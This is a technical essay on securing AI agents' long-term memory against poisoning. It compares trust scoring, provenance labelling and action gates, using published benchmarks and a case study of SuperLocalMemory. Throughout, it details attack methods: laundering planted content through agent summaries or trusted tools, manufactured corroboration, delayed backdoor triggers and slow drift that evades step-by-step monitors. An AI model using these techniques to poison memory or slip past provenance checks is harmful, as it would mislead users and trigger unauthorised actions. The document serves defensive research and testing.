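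Bhowmik's fourth defence was meant to block any turn that didn't come from the user. Like an earlier filter for suspicious phrases, it was never triggered. Every turn in the dataset counted as the user's, so the defence didn't reduce accuracy or require more computing. A trust score for sources would also appear to have no drawbacks on such data. Measuring its drawbacks requires honest entries from new sources, sources that have made mistakes and sources that are the first to report a change, since it is most likely to withhold those entries.

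## Untrusted content that arrives through a trusted source

In each of Bhardwaj's attack scenarios, the attacker wrote false entries under its own identity, so every contradiction lowered the attacker's score. An attacker can avoid this by getting a source with a good record to pass the false entry on. Laundering is any change of form or route that makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source. No prior, weight or forgetting factor corrects for it, because the system adds each outcome to the wrong source's counts.

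*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three routes for untrusted content. An agent may read a planted web page and save a paraphrase, which then looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat outside content, such as a ticket that a stranger wrote in a company's ticketing system. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to corroborate each other, which exploits the circular agreement described earlier.

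### One false entry and two possible records

Suppose somebody has checked 100 of the coding assistant's entries and found 95 correct. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the assistant now has Beta(96, 6) and a score of 0.94. It then reads a planted web page that gives a false address for the project's database server, and saves the address in a summary. SuperLocalMemory would credit this entry to the assistant. The table compares that with crediting it to the page, which the system has never seen before.

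| | Credited to the assistant | Credited to the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Counts when the entry arrives | Beta(96, 6) | Beta(1, 1) |
| Score | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Effect on the odds of the false address | Multiplies them by 16 | None |
| Score after one contradiction | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Contradictions needed to fall below 0.3 | 219 | 2 |

Catching the false entry lowers the assistant's trust score by less than 0.01, so the next false entry from the page gets a score of 0.93. If the page supplies one entry in 20 and the other 19 are right, the assistant's score settles at 0.95 and the system never blocks anything. The ticketing tool has the same problem, because a thousand accurate tickets raise the score of the one that a stranger wrote.

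Bhardwaj lists this threat as indirect injection and notes that detecting it requires provenance tracking that identifies outside content. None of SuperLocalMemory's three trust tests included this threat.

### How often summaries lose their source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* measured how often an agent's summary hides where a statement came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same statement came only from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven language models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

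In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unadopted statements became memories that read like the user's own facts, decisions or rules. The other combination stored none of them. On average, the models dropped 74.0% of unadopted statements, stored 8.2% with their source and stored 17.8% without it, so about two thirds of the statements that reached memory had lost their source. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of storing statements without their source, at 5.2%, but mainly because it stored so little.

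*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested deliberately planted memories, whereas nobody had optimised these statements to be remembered. It reports that GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories. Across models, those that were stored led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations.

Zhan and colleagues also gave the models a finished memory and a task that depended on it. A label here is a separate field showing what the agent may do, given the statement's source.

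| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The statement, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The statement and a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the text and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The statement, labelled by the least trusted source in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

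When given only the statement, the models acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorised the action. Describing the source in words helped only a little. With correct labels and no source in the text, most of the remaining errors came from GPT-5.4 mini, which took the unauthorised action 33% of the time, while no other model exceeded 2%. Enforcing the label in ordinary code is therefore safer than relying on the model to follow it.

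In a full pipeline, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and code assigned the label based on that message's sender. Saving these labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across the 350 pairs, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. Some of those pairs had been used to choose the models, but the result was similar on 70 held-out pairs, where unauthorised actions fell from ten to none and completed tasks stayed at 20.

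### The laundering test on Nous

Singh tested this attack on Nous, the memory system that multiplies the odds of a belief by a factor that depends on each claim's trust level. The false claims came through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. The same claims had always failed through a low-trust web channel. Through the tool, the attack succeeded every time if the claims inherited the tool's trust level, but never if they kept the trust level of their original source.

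Both results follow from the formula's break-even point, since claims at a high trust level can overturn an established belief and claims at 0.2 can't. Singh didn't build a mechanism for tracing a claim through a tool, so the zero is what correct tracing would achieve. Singh calls this tracing "provenance propagation" and considers it harder than the belief update.

### Limiting actions by origin

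Louck's proposed defence, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), limits which entries can lead to an action, rather than estimating how reliable a source is. When the agent writes an entry, a monitor outside the language model labels it according to the channel the content arrived on. Content from the user or an approved tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside content may not support any action.

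These labels carry over to derived content, so a summary of outside content still counts as outside content, however harmless its wording. The monitor can't track what happens inside most tools, so it gives a tool's output the least trusted label among the inputs the agent passed to it. Louck uses "non-malleable" to mean that an attacker can't raise an entry's authority by changing its form or route.

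When the agent proposes a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data, the monitor looks at the value that matters for security, such as the payee. It then works through these steps:

1. If no outside content in memory supports that value, it allows the action.
2. If outside content does support it, the monitor allows the action when at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value.
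3. Failing that, it allows the action if the user has just authorised it.
4. Otherwise it refuses.

Before the agent sends any data to the false server address, the monitor might require confirmation of the address from both the company's server registry and its hosting provider. Two parties are independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same upstream data. Two services from one vendor therefore count as one confirmation, and ten copies of a web page don't count as any. The user's authorisation covers a single use and specifies the exact tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't substitute another payee after the user has agreed.

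Louck tested the two-party requirement on three models by letting an attacker control some of the trusted parties. An attacker who controlled one party never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent parties succeeded 67% of the time. An attacker who controlled two parties on the same domain also succeeded 67% of the time when the monitor counted them separately, but never when it treated them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped an attacker who controlled two parties, but it means the user has to confirm more actions by hand.

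### What the computer-checked results cover

Louck wrote a formal model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts, and used a program to examine every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two trusted parties. The safety condition is that no outside content leads to an action without the required confirmations or the user's authorisation. The program established three results:

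- A gate that relies on an entry's content, or on a derivation record that rewording can change, can violate the condition. The program found the sequence: untrusted content enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- Without origin labels fixed at the time of writing, the model reaches a state that violates the condition.
- With TMA-NM's rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states violates it.

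To go beyond three slots, Louck stated a property that implies the safety condition and used the program to check that no single step can break it. The argument that this holds for any number of slots and sessions was made by hand, so there is still no fully computer-checked proof for memories of every size.

The positive result is less surprising than it sounds, because the gate's rule for allowing an action is the safety condition itself. The check shows that no sequence of writing, rewording and confirming can bypass the gate. It doesn't test whether a real system would label its entries correctly, because the model assumes correct labels.

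### Louck's benchmark

Louck then compared five set-ups on eight language models from six companies. Each model faced 24 direct attacks and 24 attacks through each laundering route, which makes 192 trials per route for each defence.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted parties confirm them | Legitimate actions allowed on outside content alone |
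|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Controls within one session, which assume that memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Trust scoring stopped every direct attack but had no effect on laundered ones, in which untrusted content arrives through a trusted source. Without a defence, laundered attacks succeeded 74% of the time through the agent's summaries, 68% through a tool and 61% through manufactured corroboration. Lineage tracking, which records what each entry came from, reduced the average success rate to 47%. Setting the corroboration rate to zero and leaving the other two unchanged gives the same average, so lineage tracking apparently stopped manufactured corroboration completely and did nothing about summaries or tools.

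TMA-NM's rule should produce these zeros when the labels are right. With 192 trials per route, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The two columns on legitimate actions are more informative. TMA-NM allowed every action that trusted parties had confirmed, but it always required the user's confirmation for an action based only on outside content.

Louck also ran the monitor with Mem0, a widely used memory framework that rewrites entries as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of trials without the monitor and in none of 96 with it, and the agent completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate tasks either way. Mem0's rewriting did not remove the labels because the monitor kept them separately from the text.

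### No Beta score in the benchmark

SuperLocalMemory scores the agent that writes an entry. Louck cites it as an example of trust scoring but describes it as scoring content. One of its signals, flagged content, depends on what the entry contains, but that signal counts toward the agent's score.

The appendix to Louck's paper gives the rule that the benchmark ran as "trust_score". It allows an action if any supporting entry looks benign, or if at least two entries contain the same value. The rule has no alpha or beta, keeps no record of any source, and doesn't change after a confirmation or contradiction, so the benchmark never updated a Beta score.

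The rule also made the 68% inevitable, because a laundered entry looks benign by design. The rule lets it through, and the attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence. A real content check did better in a smaller test on three models, where Louck had a language model rate entries for maliciousness from 0 to 100. With the blocking threshold at 100, which blocks almost nothing, 55.6% of laundered attacks succeeded. Lowering the threshold to 75 cut this to 25.9% without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. But the check reached zero only by blocking everything, which supports Louck's broader point that no threshold on content can separate laundered entries from honest ones.

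The benchmark's trust-scoring row is a poor guide to Beta scores, which could do better or worse than the benchmark's rule depending on the attack. If the score belongs to the writing agent or the tool, it should fail on summaries and repeated content for the reason traced above. Beta scores could do better against manufactured corroboration, because new pages at Beta(1, 1) carry no weight as evidence unless the system counts their agreement as confirmation. They would probably do worse against direct attacks, because a new page starts at 0.5 and a system that blocks sources below 0.3 would admit its first false entry.

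### Wrong labels and biased answers

TMA-NM's guarantee depends on correct labels. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, built a similar defence and measured the effect of wrong labels. Under their rule, a claim in a summary has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it, and the output of a trusted tool that reads outside data is labelled as outside data. With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through.

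When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the records of user confirmation, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they lowered the recorded risk of 10% of the actions, 11.2% succeeded. Both rates were close to the share of labels corrupted. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, because the system treats an unlabelled source as untrusted, but the success rate on legitimate actions fell to 81.4%.

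The results also show why a tester should check the stored entries as well as the agent's actions. In one set of cases, where a small model (Qwen2.5-3B) wrote the memories, only 8% of attacks led to the harmful action, but 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's own history or instructions. A more compliant model, or the same model in a later session, could still act on those memories.

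Tool output is the hardest to label correctly. Suppose the assistant asks the ticketing tool for today's open tickets. Every input to that request is trusted, but the output contains text written by strangers. TMA-NM handles this only if the developer has not listed the tool as one whose output is trusted. The monitor must also know which entry a value came from. One of Louck's supporting studies inferred this by matching text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value.

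Of the four meanings of resistance, TMA-NM covers harmful actions by the agent but not false beliefs, so biased answers are outside its scope. The agent can still show outside content along with its origin, and Louck reports that untrusted memories continued to bias answers at a high rate under every defence. If a developer asks for the database server's address and the assistant gives a false one, the developer may well paste it into a configuration file, and the agent will have taken no action for the monitor to check.

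### MemLineage's own case

Louck's lineage baseline imitates MemLineage, whose own paper reports better results. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign every memory entry so that nobody can alter its label unnoticed, and record which earlier entries influenced it. Trust labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and each recorded influence has a weight w between 0 and 1. A new entry c then gets the least safe label among its strong parents:

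label of c = the highest label among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches every later entry in a chain, provided each link's weight is above τ. The agent can still use such an entry to answer questions, but a gate refuses sensitive actions that depend on it.

In their main tests, every entry that the agent had retrieved before writing counted as a parent with a weight of 1. One test had the agent summarise an external document into memory and then, in a later session, propose an email on the strength of the summary. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted and sent the email. MemLineage kept the document's label and refused. In live trials with the model gpt-5.3-codex, the agent sent the email in 25% of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. (With so few runs, the true rate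 could still be as high as 16%.)

This is the self-summary attack that defeated Louck's lineage baseline. Louck's baseline differs in that it loses the link between the page and the summary, and then treats the summary as trusted. MemLineage also treats a summary as trusted by default when no parent's weight exceeds τ, so the criticism applies to that setting but not to the configuration in the main tests.

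Ouyang and Hou published before Louck, but they had already documented the weakness. Their default settings fail in three cases:

- The agent saves an entry without any recorded parent.
- The external parent's weight falls below τ, for example 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3.
- A long chain of summaries weakens the link. If a model that estimates the weights starts at 0.9 and each further step multiplies the weight by 0.7, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22.

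Stricter settings closed all three gaps in the checks. The setting that most disrupts harmless use refuses sensitive actions that depend on entries without parents. It also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved a direct instruction to send an email.

Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule on three models. It cut attacks through summaries from 78% to zero but left those through tools at 74%, and it blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear. Louck's criticism is therefore stronger for tools than for summaries. Ouyang and Hou recognise the danger and class tool output as only semi-trusted, because a tool may take in an attacker's content. But in their memory tests, the planted content already has an external label or an unregistered author when it arrives, so the tests don't show what happens when a trusted tool hides the content's source. Louck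 accepts that a lineage system could close this gap for tools by tying its labels to origin, and regards such a system as a form of TMA-NM.

Both designs must also limit how far an untrusted label spreads. If every note from a session inherits the label of the least trusted thing the agent read, one untrusted web page makes all the session's notes unusable for action. In the last row of Zhan and colleagues' table, this effect reduces authorised tasks to 5.1%. Tracing each claim separately avoids the problem but usually needs a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Zhan and colleagues' method, which uses a model only to identify the main supporting message, gave too much authority to 0.6% of 4,453 memories.

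Ouyang and Hou instead use a gate that checks the origin of each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, when the agent is about to act. The gate replaces an attacker's value when a trusted record supplies the right one. In a test of 13 legitimate tasks with outside content in the prompt, the agent completed nine with this gate, which blocked all 13 of the attacker's values, and none with a gate that refused every sensitive action.

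### A Beta score beneath an origin limit

Two web pages get the same origin label even if one has been right 50 times and the other wrong 50 times. A Beta score can distinguish them if the system adds each outcome to the page's counts rather than to the counts of the agent that copied the page.

One way to do this is to keep the original passage with every summary and maintain separate scores for the page's accuracy and how faithfully the assistant copies. When an entry proves false, the system checks the passage and counts the contradiction against the page if the false claim appears there, or against the assistant if it doesn't. Assuming that the two kinds of error are independent and that a miscopied entry is always wrong, the probability that an entry is correct is the product of the two scores. With a copying score of 0.98, that probability is 0.88 for an entry from a manual that scores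 0.9, and 0.49 for one from a new page. Two contradictions now block the planted page from the earlier example without counting against the assistant.

Comparing an entry with a passage is easier than judging whether the entry is true, but text written to mislead the model doing the comparison could still make the system count a contradiction against the wrong source. The ceiling on each channel's trust score, described earlier, should also depend on the original source, so that a summary of a web page can't exceed the web's limit.

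Origin would then decide what an entry may do, and the score would decide how much the agent relies on it within that limit.

| Origin | What the entry may do | What the Beta score decides |
|---|---|---|
| The user, or an approved tool with trusted inputs | Support an action | Whether the agent checks with the user first |
| The agent's own note, drawn only from trusted inputs | Inform answers | How much weight it gets against conflicting entries |
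| A web page, or any summary of one | Appear in answers with its origin shown; support an action only after two independent trusted parties or the user confirm it | Its rank, or whether the agent sees it at all |

An entry can't move into a higher row, however many confirmations it gets, so a sleeper source on the web can't gain permission to trigger a payment. The score helps most in the bottom row, where false answers are still possible and TMA-NM offers no protection.

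In the top row, the score can expose some wrong labels. If an approved tool starts to repeat strangers' false claims, contradictions accumulate against it. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a fully trusted tool's score falls below 0.8 at the fifth contradiction in a row, and the developer could then suspend its approval. But if only one ticket in 20 contains a false claim, the score stays around 0.95, so the developer has to label customers' text as outside content from the start.

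## Checking that the score works in a running system

A well-designed trust score can have no effect in a running system if another part of the program doesn't pass it the data it needs. SuperLocalMemory is the best-documented case. In April 2026, Bhardwaj reported that the system forgot low-trust entries three times faster. In August, *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, which Bhardwaj wrote with two colleagues, reported that this rule had run on every fact but had never changed how fast the system forgot any of them.

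### A rule that ran and changed nothing

Before looking up a source's trust score, the code checked whether the table of facts had a column recording each fact's author. The column was missing, so the code assumed a score of 1 for every fact, and the decay rates were the same as they would have been without the rule. The fallback was deliberate, since it lets the program open older databases, and it produced no error message.

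The missing column was in a neighbouring table, which another part of the program read without trouble. Pointing the rule at that table would only partly fix the problem, because its 4,340 rows covered 3,766 of the 5,392 facts (69.8%), and only 106 rows had an author's name in human-readable form. The developers had not made this change when they published.

Testing the score's effect would have caught the fault in SuperLocalMemory. Reading the code or tracing the program would have missed it, because the formula was correct and did run. The tester stores the same entry from a source with a score of 1 and from a source with a score of zero, then moves the clock forward until the trusted copy has lost half its strength. The other copy should fade three times as fast and be down to an eighth of its strength, but in SuperLocalMemory it would also have been at half.

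### How neutral rewards stall a score

The same audit examined two sets of Beta counts. The larger set belongs to a learner that chooses how much weight to give each retrieval channel, such as keyword search or search by meaning, and doesn't score sources. Each combination of weights has its own Beta distribution. The learner draws a random value from each distribution and uses the combination with the highest draw. It then receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and adds r to that combination's α and 1 − r to its β.

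Across three databases, the learner had tried 459 combinations a total of 5,657 times. For every combination, both counts had risen by exactly n/2, where n is the number of times the learner had used it. The software probably recorded a neutral reward of 0.5 whenever it had no evidence about the outcome. The totals prove only that the rewards averaged 0.5, since alternating ones and zeros would give the same result, but 459 exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

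A neutral reward looks harmless because it leaves the mean alone. Starting from Beta(1, 1), n neutral rewards give Beta(1 + n/2, 1 + n/2), which still has a mean of 0.5. The variance, however, is

1 / (4(n + 3))

and this shrinks as n grows. The learner becomes steadily more certain that the combination is average, so later evidence moves it less. The table applies this arithmetic to a source's trust score, with a blocking threshold of 0.3.

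| Neutral rewards so far | Counts | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one confirmation | Contradictions needed to fall below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 20 | Beta(11, 11) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.522 | 15 |
| 200 | Beta(101, 101) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.502 | 135 |

A source that nobody has ever checked could therefore supply 135 detected falsehoods, instead of two, before the agent blocked it. A forgetting factor shortens this delay. At 0.95, the counts can't total more than 20, so even an endless run of neutral rewards delays the block only to the tenth contradiction. Neutral rewards also shift the mean if the prior is asymmetric. Twenty of them lower a source from Beta(2, 1), a score of 0.67, to 0.52, although nobody has found anything wrong with it.

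### The source scores were stalled too

The smaller set of counts in the audit does score sources. It covered 37 sources, and after 629 observations each still had a mean of exactly 0.5. This learner's log shows that all 629 rewards were 0.5. The trust scores in the developers' own database had therefore never distinguished one source from another. Each source had received an average of 17 neutral rewards, which is enough to raise the number of contradictions needed to block a source from 2 to 13.

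*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* doesn't say whether this is the scorer that separated attackers from honest agents in Bhardwaj's simulated test in March. Agents in that test started at Beta(2, 1), and neutral rewards alone can never bring a score from there to exactly 0.5, so either this is a different scorer or the developers had changed the prior. The scorer received outcomes in the simulation but none from the real database. These figures come from the developers' own installations and can't show how common the fault is elsewhere. Qualixar, the company behind the software, advertises trust scores that let ten agents share one memory "without poisoning it". A developer who relies on that claim should first check the counts in their own database.

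### Two automatic checks

The developers turned the audit into two checks that anyone using the software can run. The prior-distance check compares each learner's means with the prior mean. It returns "stalled" if none has moved after a minimum number of observations, "moving" if any has, and "insufficient data" if it is too early to tell. The join-liveness check looks for the database columns that a rule needs. If one is missing, it searches the other tables for it. The developers found the author column this way.

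*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* acknowledges three flaws in the prior-distance check. The check treats a learner as stalled if it receives equal amounts of good and bad evidence. It counts the whole learner as moving if a single mean moves, even if the other 164 are stuck. It also ignores the spread of the distribution, so it can't detect the hardening shown in the table above. The first version of the join-liveness check counted the filled-in rows and wrongly indicated that the forgetting rule had no missing data, when 30% of facts had no matching row.

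It makes sense to run the prior-distance check on each source separately. A source that is right 90% of the time has only a 0.15% chance of producing exactly five confirmations and five contradictions in its first ten outcomes, so even one source with that record is worth investigating.

### The repair and a test of 120 recalls

The developers traced the stalled verdict to a mismatch between two parts of the program. To reward a retrieval, the learner had to match it with what the agent did later in the same conversation. One part filed retrievals under placeholder session names, but the part that did the matching ignored placeholders because they aren't real conversations. Each rule was sensible, but together they prevented any outcome from reaching the learner.

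The developers corrected the session names. They also changed the program so that when there is no evidence, it marks the case as unobserved and leaves both counts unchanged instead of recording a neutral reward. They later found and corrected the same fault in a second part of the program, where all 492 recorded outcome scores were exactly 0.5.

They then tested the repair on the retrieval learner with 120 recalls in each of three conditions.

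| Condition | Outcome records created | Rewards received | Combinations whose mean moved | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder session names, as before | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Real conversation names | 120 | 120 | 82 of 82 | 0.343 |
| Real conversation names, but the agent then does something unrelated | 120 | 0 | None | 0 |

The bottom row is the most reassuring, because it rules out a repair that gives rewards merely because a record exists. But *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* warns that "a controlled ablation is not a deployment result". An ablation changes or removes one component to see what difference it makes. The experiment generated the agent's behaviour itself, whereas in the developers' live database, all 165 combinations were still at their prior mean, and the 12 outcomes that had arrived since the repair were all exactly 0.5.

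The experiment also didn't test the source scores, and its reward would be a poor signal for updating them. The retrieval learner received a reward when the agent's later actions overlapped with what the learner had retrieved. An agent that believes a false server address will use it, so the overlap would count as confirmation of the source that planted the address.

### Attacks that look harmless at every step

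Even a trust score that uses real outcomes can pass a short test and still miss attacks that take effect later. A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks of four types on agents with memory: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher explains that slow drift and backdoor triggers could get past evaluations that checked one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded, so a monitor that closes an alert as soon as behaviour improves would miss them.

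The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) says the study appeared in IEEE Access and notes that simulations can't show how common such attacks are in practice. It also describes a separate demonstration by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in which hidden instructions altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries and so carried over into later sessions.

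A source's trust score can rise while an attacker gradually changes what the source says. Suppose the README has an instruction for the agent to keep backups for 90 days, and an attacker lowers the figure by 5% at each revision. A check that accepts any value within 10% of the last stored one passes every revision. After 20 of them, the figure is 32 days and the README's score has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. Comparing each revision with the value the user originally approved would catch the third one.

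When a poisoned entry has a delayed trigger, the score receives no evidence against it until it is too late. The article in Stuff gives the example of a sentence slipped into an employee's notebook, stating that requests from a certain person already have approval. The sentence has no effect until that person makes a request. If the memory system counts every uneventful session before then as a confirmation, the source gains trust. Recording those sessions as neutral rewards makes the score harder to change later, so they should leave both counts unchanged.

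Some attacks leave a recognisable sequence of actions. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up email addresses through a visible call to memory. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a fact and then send an email, which rarely happened in sessions where no data was stolen. Looking for this sequence wouldn't work with an agent such as Hermes, which loads its memory into every session and so has no such call to observe.

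### Log every update with its evidence

The retrieval learner kept no record of individual rewards, so its developers had to infer that they were neutral. For the source scores, they could simply look. A memory system should record, for each change to a count:

- the entry, its source and the original passage;
- the verdict, and the evidence behind it;
- the source of that evidence;
- the counts before and after, and the version of the update rule.

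The agent should not be able to edit this log. An ordinary program can then recalculate every score from the log and compare it with the stored score, which would expose a scoring rule that differs from its documentation.

The log also lets the developer withdraw evidence that later proves false. With plain counts, the developer subtracts the outcome from the count. With a forgetting factor λ, the developer subtracts the outcome's current weight, which is λ^(n − i) for the i-th of n outcomes. At λ = 0.95, an outcome from 20 steps ago has a weight of 0.36.

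### Plant sources of known quality

A monitor shouldn't rely on evidence from the component it monitors. One of SuperLocalMemory's monitors used search results to judge whether search was working, and it reported a healthy system for over an hour while search by meaning was switched off. Planted sources avoid this problem because the tester knows in advance which entries are true. The expected results below assume a Beta(1, 1) prior, a threshold of 0.3 and equal weights.

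| Planted source | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Always false | The agent blocks it at the second contradiction | Contradictions don't reach the counts |
| Always true | Its score reaches 0.9 after eight confirmations | Confirmations don't reach the counts |
| True 100 times, then always false | The agent blocks it at the 235th contradiction, or at about the 24th with a forgetting factor of 0.95 | The forgetting rule doesn't run |
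| Supplies only entries that nobody can check | Both counts stay at 1 | The system treats missing evidence as neutral or as a confirmation |
| First to report a real change | Its score doesn't fall | The system treats its existing memory as the truth |
| False text that a trusted tool repeats | The contradiction counts against the text's original source | The system has lost the text's origin |

The tester should run these in a copy of the memory, so that the false entries can't mislead users. Yang and colleagues offer a good model. They change a single tool result and leave the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results alone, so any difference in later sessions must come from that change. For a sleeper or a delayed trigger, the run has to continue well past the point where the source turns bad or the trigger appears.

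### Count what got in and who was shut out

The tester should count how many false entries the agent accepts before it blocks a source, including those it never checked. If the agent checks a share s of the source's entries and blocks the source at the k-th contradiction, it will have accepted about k/s false entries. For example, a sleeper blocked at the 24th contradiction gets about 120 false entries into memory if the agent checks one in five. The tester should also record how many of these entries reached the model, and how many led to the belief or action the attacker intended.

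Testing also needs to measure how often the agent blocks honest sources. With the settings above, a new source that is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of ever being blocked. The chance rises to about 4% for a source that is right 80% of the time, and about 10% at 70%. If the agent blocks many more honest sources than this, the checks are probably marking true entries as false. A small test can easily miss this problem. If the agent blocks none of 30 planted honest sources, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 planted sources, again with none blocked.

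It's best to measure protection and lost usefulness in the same experiment. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) does this by running clean and poisoned versions of each test while varying one stage of the memory at a time. Across 11 language models, usefulness and risk changed together at the retrieval stage. A developer who tightens a retrieval block should therefore expect to lose some useful entries.

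### Re-examine old entries when a score falls

When a source's score falls, live scores also reduce the weight of its earlier entries, but some of those entries may already have shaped summaries or decisions. The developer should set a score, perhaps above the blocking threshold, at which the system queues the source's old entries for checking. The queue should start with entries that can lead to an action, followed by those the agent retrieves most often. The date of the earliest known false entry helps narrow the search, though an attacker may have planted others before it.

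If the agent has done something harmful, the developer also needs to find which entry caused it. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which an agent books a flight and pays through an attacker's address. One retrieved entry looked suspicious but was a decoy, while the entry containing the false payment address looked normal. Only neutralising the normal-looking entry changed the outcome. To find such an entry, the developer has to replay the task once for each retrieved entry, leaving out a different one each time. Ten entries require ten replays for one bad action, so this method suits an investigation better than routine monitoring. It can also fail if two entries contain the same false address, because leaving out only one changes nothing. Leaving out all the entries from one source at a time solves this if both came from the same source.

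### Test the clean-up before an attack

Deleting a bad source's entries doesn't remove what the agent wrote after reading them. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows planted content from the time it is written to memory, through its later use, to its repair, and a developer can run the same kind of test. The developer plants a false server address and lets the agent summarise it, use it in a task and save a procedure based on it. The developer then removes the source and everything derived from it. Searching the memory for the address finds any remaining exact copies, and repeating the original task can expose paraphrases. If the removal worked, the agent should behave as it does with a copy of the memory that never held the address.

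When SuperLocalMemory erases a fact, it deletes it from three indexes and then queries them to confirm that nothing is left. This worked in all 200 test runs. But it starts from a list of facts to erase, so somebody must first find any facts derived from the poisoned entry. In the developers' own database, 1,626 of the 5,392 facts had no recorded author, so a search by author would have missed them. The confirmation also doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. Restoring an old backup could bring back poisoned facts, so the developer should keep the list of deletions and apply it again after every restore.

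The bad entries may also have changed other sources' scores. If the agent used the false address to check the README, it will have counted the README's correct address as a contradiction, and deleting the false entry doesn't reverse that. The developer can search the log for every verdict that relied on a deleted entry, withdraw those outcomes and recalculate the scores. To test this, the rehearsal should include an accurate source that the planted entry contradicts, and it succeeds only if that source's earlier score is restored.
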